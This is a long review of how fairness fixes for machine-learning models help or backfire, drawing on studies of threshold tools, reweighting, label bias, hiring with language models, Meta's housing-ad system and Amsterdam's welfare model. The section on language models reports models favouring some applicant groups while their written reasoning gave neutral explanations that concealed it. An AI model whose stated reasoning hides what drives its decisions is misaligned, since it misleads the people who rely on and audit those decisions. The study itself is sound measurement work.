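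Levelling down can also be a way to force change. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. This put pressure on the state and was meant to be temporary. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly degrade or withhold a model until it works acceptably for every group. For diagnosis, withholding a model is much better than degrading it, because a hospital knows when it doesn't have a model, but patients whose cancers are missed by a degraded model don't know that it was deliberately weakened.

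Scarcity is thus the most important reply in practice, and it applies to some diagnostic systems too. In the screening example, a clinic that can afford only 3,700 follow-up scans can't adopt either minimum rate without taking scans from group 1. Equal rates at 75 per cent are then a transfer, with 50 fewer cancers detected in group 1 and 50 more in group 2. If the clinic can pay for more scans, the loss to group 1 is avoidable. X-ray triage is similar, because moving one patient up the queue makes others wait longer.

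A shortage of scans can justify moving a threshold or reserving places, but not the falls in AUROC that Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found. If a model ranks patients less accurately in every group, more of the available scans go to people who don't need them.

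## Conditions under which a fix fails or backfires

The same fairness method can help in one study and do harm in another. Several researchers have looked for the conditions under which it does each, and some have built datasets in which they know what causes the gap between groups.

### A small gap to begin with

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, a post-processing tool from Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, to data on crime, income, law students, consumer and farm loans, health care and schooling. Eight evaluations with two or three models each gave 21 cases. The target was demographic parity, so the gap here is the difference in positive prediction rates between the groups with the highest and lowest rates.

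The tool narrowed gaps that started above 20 percentage points in 9 of 14 cases, and widened gaps that started below 5 points in 3 of 4. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap before deciding whether to apply the tool.

The five failures among the large gaps turned out to be measurement problems. Four came from COMPAS and a census income dataset, where some groups were tiny. The COMPAS test data included only one Native American defendant, so that group's positive rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the tool narrowed the gap for all six models on these two datasets. With logistic regression on the census data, the gap fell from 30 points to 11.

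The fifth failure involved a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, that predicted students' maths results. Narla had set the thresholds on the training records. The model fitted those records perfectly, so its scores for those students were a poor guide to its scores for new ones. With these thresholds, the gap rose from 24 points to 36. Thresholds set on held-out records cut it from 24 to 1.

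After these checks, the tool narrowed every large gap, although 5 of the 14 cases use the same law-school data. The smallest groups were left out, and their data are too sparse to show whether the tool works for them.

The evidence on small gaps is much weaker. All four cases come from two loan datasets, and in one of these the groups are types of business instead of people:

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after |
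|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Consumer loans, boosted trees | 2.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Farm loans, logistic regression | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |
| Farm loans, boosted trees | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

These gaps were small partly because the models predicted very few defaults. The boosted trees flagged about 2 per cent of farm loans, which leaves little room for a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the models were far from fair, with the boosted trees flagging the poorest quarter of consumer borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The tool brought that ratio to 0.97, and on the farm loans it brought the ratio between partnerships and corporations from 0.65 to 1.04.

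Besides aiming for parity, the tool chose thresholds that maximise the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which meant flagging far more loans. On the farm loans, the share flagged rose to between 16 and 19 per cent. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of the new objective from that of the parity target would require a run with the objective alone. Without that run, we can't conclude from four cases that a small gap makes the tool backfire. A different danger is that the tool can reach parity by predicting too many defaults. On the consumer loans, it predicted default for about 40 per cent of borrowers in every income group, twice the actual default rate.

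### Too few people in a group

Small gaps call for caution because a fix responds to the measured gap, which includes chance error. If the true rate is 70 per cent, a measurement from 1,000 people is typically off by 1.4 percentage points, one from 100 people by 4.6 points, and one from 25 people by 9.2 points.

Suppose that the measured gap is typically off by 6 points, and that a developer removes all of it, half of it or none of it. The typical gap that remains among new people is then:

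| Correction | True gap of 4 points | True gap of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Half | 3.6 points | 10.4 points |
| Full | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |

Full correction is clearly best for the large gap but worse than doing nothing for the small one, where the developer mostly corrects for chance. For the small gap, half a correction does slightly better than full correction or none, because it removes part of the real gap and introduces only half of the error.

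Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, found that this kind of error matters in practice. They applied three fixes to random forests: reweighting, the version of equalized-odds post-processing that flips predictions at random, and a more general flipping method of their own. They ran nine experiments, each with its own dataset and fairness measure, and repeated each one on 100 different splits into training and test data.

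None of the three fixes worked consistently. In nearly every experiment, the results varied widely between splits, and on many splits the model was less fair after the fix than before it. Accuracy also usually fell. The uncertainty in the fairness measure was typically about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

To explain the variation, Agrawal and colleagues analyse a model's combined score for error and unfairness:

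λ × error + (1 − λ) × gap

For a sample of m people, the gap term adds this much to the variance of the score:

(1 − λ)² × Σ kₐ² σₐ² / (m πₐ)

Here the sum runs over the groups, πₐ is group a's share of the sample, σₐ² is the variance of individual results within the group, and kₐ is how strongly the penalty responds to a change in the group's rate. A heavier weight on fairness therefore makes the score less stable, and a group with 5 per cent of the sample contributes ten times as much variance as a group with 50 per cent. In a simulation with 20,000 records, the fairness measure became more variable as one group became rarer.

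The theorem describes how much a given model's score varies from sample to sample. It doesn't prove that training with a fairness constraint produces a less stable model, although that would naturally follow if training relies on the unstable score.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested partial correction. For reweighting, they chose weights between 1 and the full fairness weight, and for post-processing, they reduced the probability of flipping each answer. Partial correction gave fairer results on new data in 12 of 27 combinations of experiment and fix. It is therefore worth trying, but a developer needs separate data to choose its strength.

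Sampling error doesn't account for all of the failures, because some come from the same mismatch between method and measure as in the toolkit study. Five of the nine experiments aimed to equalize the *false omission rate*, the share of people given a "no" who are truly positive, but equalized-odds post-processing doesn't target that rate.

### The wrong groups

Most fixes require the developer to choose which groups to compare, and the obvious choice, the groups that show the gap, can be the wrong one. One chest X-ray model performed better for one sex, but balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data did not help. Later researchers found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these were more common in one sex. When they balanced the test data for drains and wires, the model performed equally well for men and women.

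Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation with four datasets. In the X-ray version, the task was to detect effusions. They selected training scans so that the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95 per cent of scans of one sex and 80 per cent of the other. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis. The other datasets, of coloured digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, had the same structure.

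On data with the same pattern as the training scans, the ordinary model's accuracy differed by 12 percentage points between the sexes but by only 6 between patients with and without pacemakers. A developer would therefore probably have balanced by sex.

The researchers gave the same methods different groups. These are the average results of GroupDRO and resampling over the four datasets, with the groups named as in the X-ray version:

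| Groups given to the method | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Pacemaker | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Groups based on the pacemaker and the diagnosis worked best for closing the gap between the sexes. Groups based on sex alone did no better than random ones.

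These two methods can only change how much each group counts. Whatever weight they give each sex, the pacemaker still matches the diagnosis in 80 to 95 per cent of the reweighted scans, so it remains a useful shortcut. If the groups are defined by both pacemaker and diagnosis, the methods can give equal weight to sick patients with a pacemaker, sick patients without one, and the two corresponding groups of healthy patients, so the pacemaker no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Grouping by pacemaker alone fails because half of the training scans show one, so the groups are already balanced.

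Alloula and colleagues calculated how close each choice of groups could bring the training data to the unbiased test data. Models did better when the choice of groups could bring the two datasets closer, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

On average, choosing the wrong groups lowered accuracy by only about one point, less than the variation between training runs, but some individual results were much worse. Across four methods and four datasets, grouping by sex or its equivalent reduced overall performance on the unbiased test data in 10 of 16 experiments. The largest fall was 0.14 in AUROC, for a method that aligns the groups' representations.

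Mistakes in the group labels mattered less than the choice of groups. GroupDRO and resampling began to perform worse when more than 10 per cent of the pacemaker and diagnosis labels were wrong, but still beat ERM when half were wrong. Splitting the groups more finely made little difference.

A simple fix can work very well when the group label identifies the cause of the disparity. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, generated 2,002 artificial brain scans and added a harmless change in shape to 70 per cent of the diseased brains and 30 per cent of the healthy ones. When the change was close to the diseased region, an ordinary network detected disease in 94 per cent of diseased scans with the change and 74 per cent of those without it. Reweighting by the change and the diagnosis brought the rates to 84 and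 85 per cent.

Overall accuracy fell from 88 to 84 per cent, about what the network achieved on scans without the added change. It fell because the reweighted network no longer benefited from a shortcut that happened to work on the test scans, not because the network had lost diagnostic skill.

Both experiments depend on knowing the cause in advance, which developers rarely do. Alloula and colleagues also tested only one cause, a misleading correlation that disappears in the test data, so grouping by sex might still help if, for instance, the training data contain too few women. But their results give developers good reason to look for differences between groups, such as devices and scanners, before balancing anything.

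### A new hospital

A model that meets a fairness target at one hospital may not meet it at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. The methods included empirical risk minimization (ERM), resampling, GroupDRO and two that use an adversary to remove group information from the network's representations. They then tested the models on five datasets from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

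On the Boston scans, ordinary models missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. GroupDRO and an adversarial method could close that gap with similar AUROC. But among models for identifying scans with no problem, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as is mathematically expected when base rates differ.

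Elsewhere, the results depended heavily on the diagnosis and the groups. For each of 16 combinations, the researchers checked whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps on the external scans:

- For effusion and age, they almost always did, with a correlation of 0.98.
- For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
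- The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

Overall AUROC transferred much more reliably, so a hospital that checks only a model's overall performance could miss a new gap between groups.

Gaps can appear because a change of hospital affects groups differently. One ordinary model, trained on the California scans to recognise patients with no problem, wrongly called sick men and sick women healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart, so a fairness constraint on that data would have had almost nothing to correct. On the Boston scans, the error rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 points for women, and the gap widened to 3.2 points.

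Yang, Zhang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model for use elsewhere. They discarded models whose AUROC was well below that of the best ERM model and compared eight ways of choosing among the rest, across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose representations contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, an adversarial one that removes group information did best.

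The published p-values for these comparisons, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, overstate the certainty of the result, apparently because 1,000 random resamplings of the same 42 combinations were counted as separate observations. The rule may also be specific to images, because Parikh, Petersen and colleagues found that removing group information seriously harmed results on tabular data. The rule would be a poor choice for a disease in which sex or age is a real cause.

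Newer models probably still have this problem, since the gaps that Askari and Golnari found in 2026 also differed between datasets. It also occurs outside hospitals, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a model for checking welfare applications.

### Biased labels

Every fix that compares error rates relies on records of who is truly positive. If those records are less accurate for one group, a fix can equalise the measured error rates and leave the true ones unequal.

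Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups have an effusion, and that 30 of the cases in each group are subtle. Doctors record every case in group 1 but miss all the subtle ones in group 2. In this invented example, the model works equally well in both groups until the developer "corrects" it:

| | Group 1 | Group 2, before the fix | Group 2, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases found | 69 of 100 (69%) | 63 of 70 (90%) | 48 of 70 (69%) |
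| True cases found | 69 of 100 (69%) | 69 of 100 (69%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |

When doctors overlook the harder cases of a disease in group 2, the measured rates include only the easy cases, so the model seems to favour that group. If the developer raises the group's threshold until the measured rates match, the patients whose disease doctors overlooked get less help from the model too.

Random mistakes in the labels can also do harm. Let q be the share of people recorded as positive in a group who truly are positive. If the mistakes are unrelated to anything else about a person, then:

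measured true positive rate = q × true positive rate + (1 − q) × false positive rate

The second term accounts for people who are recorded as positive but are really negative, whom the model flags at the false positive rate. With perfect labels, q is 1 and the measured rate is correct.

Now take two groups that are identical except that one has mistakes in its labels, and a model that treats them alike. The measured true positive rates can match only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. Such a model flags sick and healthy people equally often, so it is useless. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove a result of this kind and show a milder version of the problem on the Adult income dataset. They reversed 30 per cent of women's labels at random, then trained one model without a fairness goal and another with the reductions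 method, which tried to equalise true positive rates:

| | Women, no fix | Women, fix | Men, no fix | Men, fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 78% | 47% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% | 80% | 73% |

The gap in true positive rates fell from about 5 points to 2, but the model became much worse at telling positive cases from negative ones. Men lost the most accuracy, even though their labels were correct.

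Biased labels can also hide a growing gap. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that outline an object in an image, as a surgeon might need for a tumour. They used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines in the labels for some of the women. They scored each predicted outline by the area it shared with the reference outline, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. The gaps between men and women were:

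| Share of women with a wrong outline | Gap measured with the faulty labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

The true gap had tripled, but the model would have looked slightly fairer to someone who had only the faulty labels. It had probably learned to draw women's outlines too small, so its outlines matched those labels more often.

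Fairness penalties didn't help on these photographs. With half of the women's outlines wrong, the true gap was 5.5 points under ordinary training and between 5.6 and 5.8 points with penalties for violating demographic parity, equalized odds or both. Adversarial training increased it to 6.7 points. The paper concludes that such methods fail under biased labels, but on its skin photographs, penalties reduced the true gap between lighter and darker skin from about 20 points to between 13 and 14, while average performance fell by about 2 points.

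Parikh, Frank and colleagues did much better with a method that learns each group's labelling style and then draws every outline in the style of the group with better labels. On the faces, it cut the true gap from 5.5 points to 0.5 and raised average performance. Someone has to identify the group with better labels, however, and the method can't help if every group's labels are wrong in the same way. When all the women's outlines were wrong, it reduced the gap from 21 points but still left about 9.

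Biased labels also distort estimates of how much fairness fixes reduce accuracy. If a fix corrects a prejudice in the labels, its predictions match them less often, so it looks less accurate. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) therefore include a dataset with two labels for each of 856 students: other people's predictions of how the student would do at school, and the actual result. They train models on the predictions and test them on the results. Datasets like this are rare and usually small, so most of the accuracy losses in published comparisons are measured against labels that nobody has checked.

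### Instructions to language models

People who use large language models often try the simpler fix of telling the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had found that this worked in hiring tests that gave a model pairs of résumés differing only in a name or pronoun that suggested the applicant's race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether it still worked when the task looked more like real hiring.

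Researchers tested four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of principles, using real résumés from people in information technology. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. In the simple test, the instructions left almost no difference between groups. The researchers then kept the instructions but added details such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10 per cent.

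With these details, the models recommended interviews at rates that differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Any differences favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral explanations for these decisions, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

Removing names from résumés isn't a complete fix, because differences also appeared between anonymous résumés that mentioned a university attended mainly by Black students, such as Howard or Morehouse, and those that mentioned a comparable university attended mainly by White students. The differences shrank when the researchers removed information about race from inside the model, which suggests that race explained part of them, though a university can indicate other things too.

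They did this by editing the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that signal different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the averages, scaled by how much each number normally varies. This gives a direction u that represents race inside the model.
3. Find the value b halfway between the two groups along that direction.
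4. Whenever the model processes a résumé, move its activations v to that halfway value:

v + (b − v·u)u

Karvonen and Marks repeated this for sex and applied the edits at each layer of the model. The differences in interview rates fell below 1 percentage point in most tests and never exceeded 2.5. The directions came from short artificial examples about many kinds of decision, yet they also worked on real résumés with realistic company details. The researchers suggest that a model represents race or sex similarly across many situations, whereas no instruction can cover every wording of a task.

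The edits lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than 0.5 per cent for Gemma 2 and Mistral but by 1 to 3.7 per cent for Gemma 3. The overall share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The method requires access to a model's activations, so an employer who uses a model through an ordinary commercial service can't apply it.

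This experiment measures whether a model treats identical résumés alike. A model could pass and still be worse at picking out good candidates in one group, for example because it has less information about the schools and employers on their résumés. Measuring that performance gap would require data on how the people did once hired.

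## Fixes tried in deployed systems and pilots

Most studies test fairness fixes on a fixed dataset. Once a system is in use, new people arrive, customers pay for results and staff act on the output, and any of these can change what a fix achieves. Studies of real systems can reveal effects that benchmarks leave out, such as higher prices or unmanageable caseloads. But organisations rarely run a system with and without the fix side by side, so it is often hard to tell what the fix caused.

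### Meta's housing advertisements

Outside researchers did manage a side-by-side comparison in the case of Meta, the owner of Facebook. Advertisers on Meta's platforms choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's algorithms decide which of those people actually see it. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex and so discriminated in who saw housing advertisements. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same day. The company agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which is meant to make the people who see a housing advertisement resemble those eligible to see it.

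The settlement measures the difference between these two audiences as a *variance*, which is unrelated to the estimator variance of a model. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formula, which Meta applies separately to sex and to race:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share of group g − delivered share of group g|

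The delivered share is the group's share of the advertisement's *impressions* (the times it appeared on a screen). The eligible share is the group's share of all advertising impressions the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. Suppose men have an eligible share of 50 per cent but a delivered share of 40 per cent. The variance is then 10 per cent, and Meta would have to move a tenth of the advertisement's impressions from women to men to remove it.

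The Justice Department announced Meta's targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be 10 per cent or less for 91.7 per cent of housing advertisements, and the variance by race had to be that low for 81 per cent. Meta estimates race from surname and zip code.

To meet the targets, Meta intervenes in the auction that decides which advertisement a person sees. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

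total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the person is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. Meta (2023) describes the adjustment as a loop:

1. Wait until enough people have seen the advertisement, then measure their sex and estimated race as group totals, with some random noise to protect privacy.
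2. Compare these totals with the eligible audience.
3. When a chance comes to show the advertisement to someone new, feed the latest measurement and a numerical summary of that person into a controller, which Meta has trained by trial and error on past data.
4. Raise or lower the bid as the controller directs, which makes the advertisement more or less likely to win.
5. Keep measuring and adjusting until the campaign ends.

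The controller doesn't receive anyone's sex or race. It can shift impressions between groups only because the summary of each person carries some information about which group they belong to.

This system is close to post-processing, because it leaves the prediction of who will click unchanged and alters only how that prediction affects the auction. Its target resembles demographic parity, since it concerns who sees the advertisement rather than how accurate the predictions are. It therefore does not strictly remedy a gap in performance between groups, but it raises the same question of whether anyone gains when a gap closes.

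### What the outside audit found

Imana and colleagues had no access to Meta's data, so they bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled only one in each pair as a housing advertisement, which switches the system on. Real housing advertisements must carry the label, so they used six other advertisements: one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services, and two for universities. They tested each for race and for sex on three separate audiences, which made 36 pairs. Every copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

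The system met the settlement's requirements. It reduced the racial variance from above 10 per cent in all 18 race tests to below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. The variance for sex needed less correction because it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of the 18 tests.

However, across the 36 pairs, switching the system on lowered the mean number of people the advertisements reached by 9.82 per cent and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 per cent. These are nearly the same finding, since an advertiser with a fixed budget who reaches fewer people pays more for each one.

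Imana and colleagues also counted the people reached in each group for the hair product advertisement, which normally went mostly to Black women. In four of six comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement with the system on. In another, one group lost a lot of exposure and the other did not gain a similar amount. This is levelling down in a commercial product, although the group counts come from one advertisement and a few small campaigns.

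The finding about cost is more reliable than the one about variance. Meta doesn't publish the eligible shares, so the audit estimated them by averaging the delivered shares of all the advertisements that ran with the system on. This method assumes the system works, and it almost guarantees that those advertisements will look closer to the target than the others. An independent check supports the estimate, though. Black people made up about 43 per cent of the uploaded names that Meta matched to real accounts, and the estimated eligible share was 42 per cent.

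There are other reasons for caution:

- The two copies in each pair ran on different audiences, so that they would not bid against each other. They may have faced different competition from other advertisers.
- Meta doesn't report the race of people who see an advertisement. Imana and colleagues took Black and White people from different parts of North Carolina and inferred race from where the impressions appeared.
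- The system took a few hours to have an effect, and Meta itself lists delays in measurement and advertisements with few impressions as difficulties. Its effect on cost could be different in campaigns that run for weeks.

Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, which have no agreed targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. With a job or credit label, the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent with no label. The legal target seems to have mattered more than the technology, although this test again used a single advertisement on three audiences.

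### A cheaper way to balance the audience

Imana and colleagues then tried a much simpler method. They split the $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

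This suggests that much of the lost reach comes from how Meta built its system rather than from balancing itself. But the comparison was with Meta's system, not with an unadjusted campaign, so balancing could still reduce reach. Some of the advantage might also come from running four small campaigns instead of a larger one. Equal budgets also don't guarantee equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach.

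A landlord could not easily copy the method, because the settlement forbids Meta from offering housing advertisers any targeting option that directly describes a protected characteristic. Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using the estimates of race it already makes.

### Gaps in the settlement's terms

The settlement's variance measure is based on the number of impressions rather than the number of people reached. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

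It also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. Up to 19 per cent of advertisements may miss the 10 per cent target for race. Imana and colleagues estimated how much this could exempt using 32,867 political advertisements from Meta's public library, assuming that housing campaigns vary in size in a similar way. The largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all impressions. Meta could in principle leave the biggest campaigns unadjusted and still comply, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

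The terms also don't stop total exposure from falling. Guidehouse, which Meta pays to check its compliance, verified that Meta had met its targets. But Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, which don't include costs, so its reports could not have shown that advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five of these reports up to the end of 2024.

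The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, and neither side appears to have announced an extension. A Meta help page that ConductAtlas (2026) archived in September 2026 still mentions housing advertisements alongside those for jobs and financial products, but this isn't enough to establish whether Meta still runs the system.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested its fix on real applicants and then abandoned the model. The model, called Smart Check, was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own records and gave them the aggregate results.

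The model computed a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, excluding nationality, sex and other protected characteristics. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. False positives therefore subjected people to intrusive investigations they had done nothing to warrant.

Whether the first version was biased against people without Dutch citizenship depended on the measure:

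| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures but better on the last, because a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right. The figures imply that 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. An imperfect model can't equalise every measure when base rates differ this much.

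The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers it was meant to replace.

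To correct this, the city reweighted the training data:

| Past investigation found | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | More weight | Less weight |
| Not worth investigating | Less weight | More weight |

The new weights weakened the link between nationality and the outcome, so facts that happened to indicate a person's nationality became less useful for predicting the outcome. This is a pre-processing method, but like post-processing and in-processing, it worked with the records the city already had.

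The fix seemed to succeed on applications from 2021 and 2022, where Western and non-Western applicants now had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. But the gap in how often a flag was wrong grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

### What happened in the live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on every new application. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also failed in its main purpose, because investigations increased and were about as likely as before to find a problem. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

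Lighthouse Reports traces the excess of investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model flags 50 per cent of the applications that need investigating and 30 per cent of those that don't:

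| Applications that need investigating, per 1,000 | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 150 | 63% |
| 70 | 35 | 279 | 11% |

The model hasn't changed, but most of its flags are now wrong. The city could easily have raised the threshold, which would have reduced the number of wrongful flags.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, or part of the difference may have been due to chance because the pilot was short. The new pattern also resembled the caseworkers' pattern of wrongly investigating women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Nobody can tell which explanation is right because the city didn't run the original model or the old manual process alongside the new one. The city also couldn't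 fully reproduce its earlier figures when it reran the analysis for the journalists, although the differences didn't change the overall findings.

Even so, the case shows a risk for any fix that relies on existing records. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement, and the people in the records were not typical of the people who apply. Group thresholds or a fairness penalty fitted to the same past investigations would have had both problems. A fix can hold up on later data, as Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani's thresholds for public programmes still narrowed gaps in a later period. But a good result on old cases was not enough to show that Amsterdam's model was ready for new ones.

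### Software that the customer can't change

Unlike Amsterdam, which built its own model and could retrain it, many public bodies buy a model under a contract that usually forbids them from inspecting or altering it. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, asked what such a customer can do about unequal errors. They studied early-warning systems, which colleges use to identify new students who may not finish their programme, so that an adviser can contact them.

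Researchers could not experiment on the system that a college in Ontario, Canada, had bought, so they built a replica using the same general type of model and 168,550 of the college's student records. They treated the replica as a black box and applied six fixes to its predictions, one of which also used the college's own data about students. They dropped a seventh method because it handles only two groups at a time and would have needed months of computation.

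In the table, a "missed" student is one who did not complete the programme in time and whom the system did not flag. The figures compare domestic and international students among 42,138 whose records had played no part in building the replica or fitting the fixes:

| Fix | Predictions changed | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international | Missed, domestic | Missed, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
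| None | – | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| GetFair (tunes one threshold for everyone) | 942 | 21% | 8% | 50% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers (readjust scores within each group) | 0 | 24% | 8% | 44% | 56% |
| Reject option (changes borderline predictions by group) | 1,141 | 29% | 8% | 38% | 58% |
| MBS (flips predictions with a high "bias score") | 76 | 24% | 9% | 44% | 55% |
| Bias mitigation (asks how a prediction would change with the student's group) | 706 | 24% | 4% | 44% | 77% |
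| GBCP (sets group thresholds for equal flag rates) | 15,485 | 53% | 56% | 16% | 9% |

Decoupled classifiers changed nothing, which is unsurprising because the replica's scores were already calibrated within each group.

The reject option and bias mitigation both widened the gap in flag rates. McConvey and colleagues had programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged and give it more predictions of success. International students were the smaller group, but the replica already predicted success for a larger share of them than of other students. In an early-warning system, students who are predicted to succeed don't get a call from an adviser. Bias mitigation removed 706 international students from the list, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56 to 77 per cent.

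McConvey and colleagues reran both methods, treating the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. The reject option then cut the gap in flag rates from 16 points to 9, but the share of struggling domestic students it missed rose from 44 to 50 per cent. Bias mitigation made no changes.

They use the term *fairness theatre* for fixes that improve the numbers on a dashboard while students face as many errors as before, or more. In the clearest case, MBS closed a gap of only 3.5 percentage points between how often the replica correctly recognised successful men and successful women. It did this by predicting success for nearly everyone, which raised the share of struggling students it missed from 56 to 84 per cent among women and from 41 to 73 per cent among men.

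### What a customer can correct

The results are weaker evidence against post-processing in general than against these particular versions of it. GBCP flagged half of all students because McConvey and colleagues set that target. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. A target of 18 per cent in each group would have kept the total number of flags about the same as before.

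Equal flag rates are a questionable goal because the published rates imply that about 34 per cent of domestic students and 16 per cent of international students did not succeed. A customer who has the scores, the groups and past outcomes could instead set each group's threshold to catch the same share of its struggling students. None of the six fixes did this directly. If the replica caught 56 per cent of struggling international students, the same share as for domestic students, it would find roughly 350 more of them in the test data. It would also flag more students who didn't need help, and the college would have to hire advisers or drop other students from the list.

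Other problems are out of the customer's reach:

- **The ranking.** The replica's AUROC was 0.86, and no threshold can raise it.
- **The outcome.** The college's definition of failure combines students who ran out of money, moved to another institution or failed their courses. These students need different help or none, and no adjustment to a single score can separate them.
- **Missing information.** Only 154 students had a recorded gender other than male or female, or none at all, and only 42 of them were in the test data. That is too few to set a reliable threshold. The college had recorded whether students were the first in their family to attend college for only 47 per cent of them, so the study could not examine that group.

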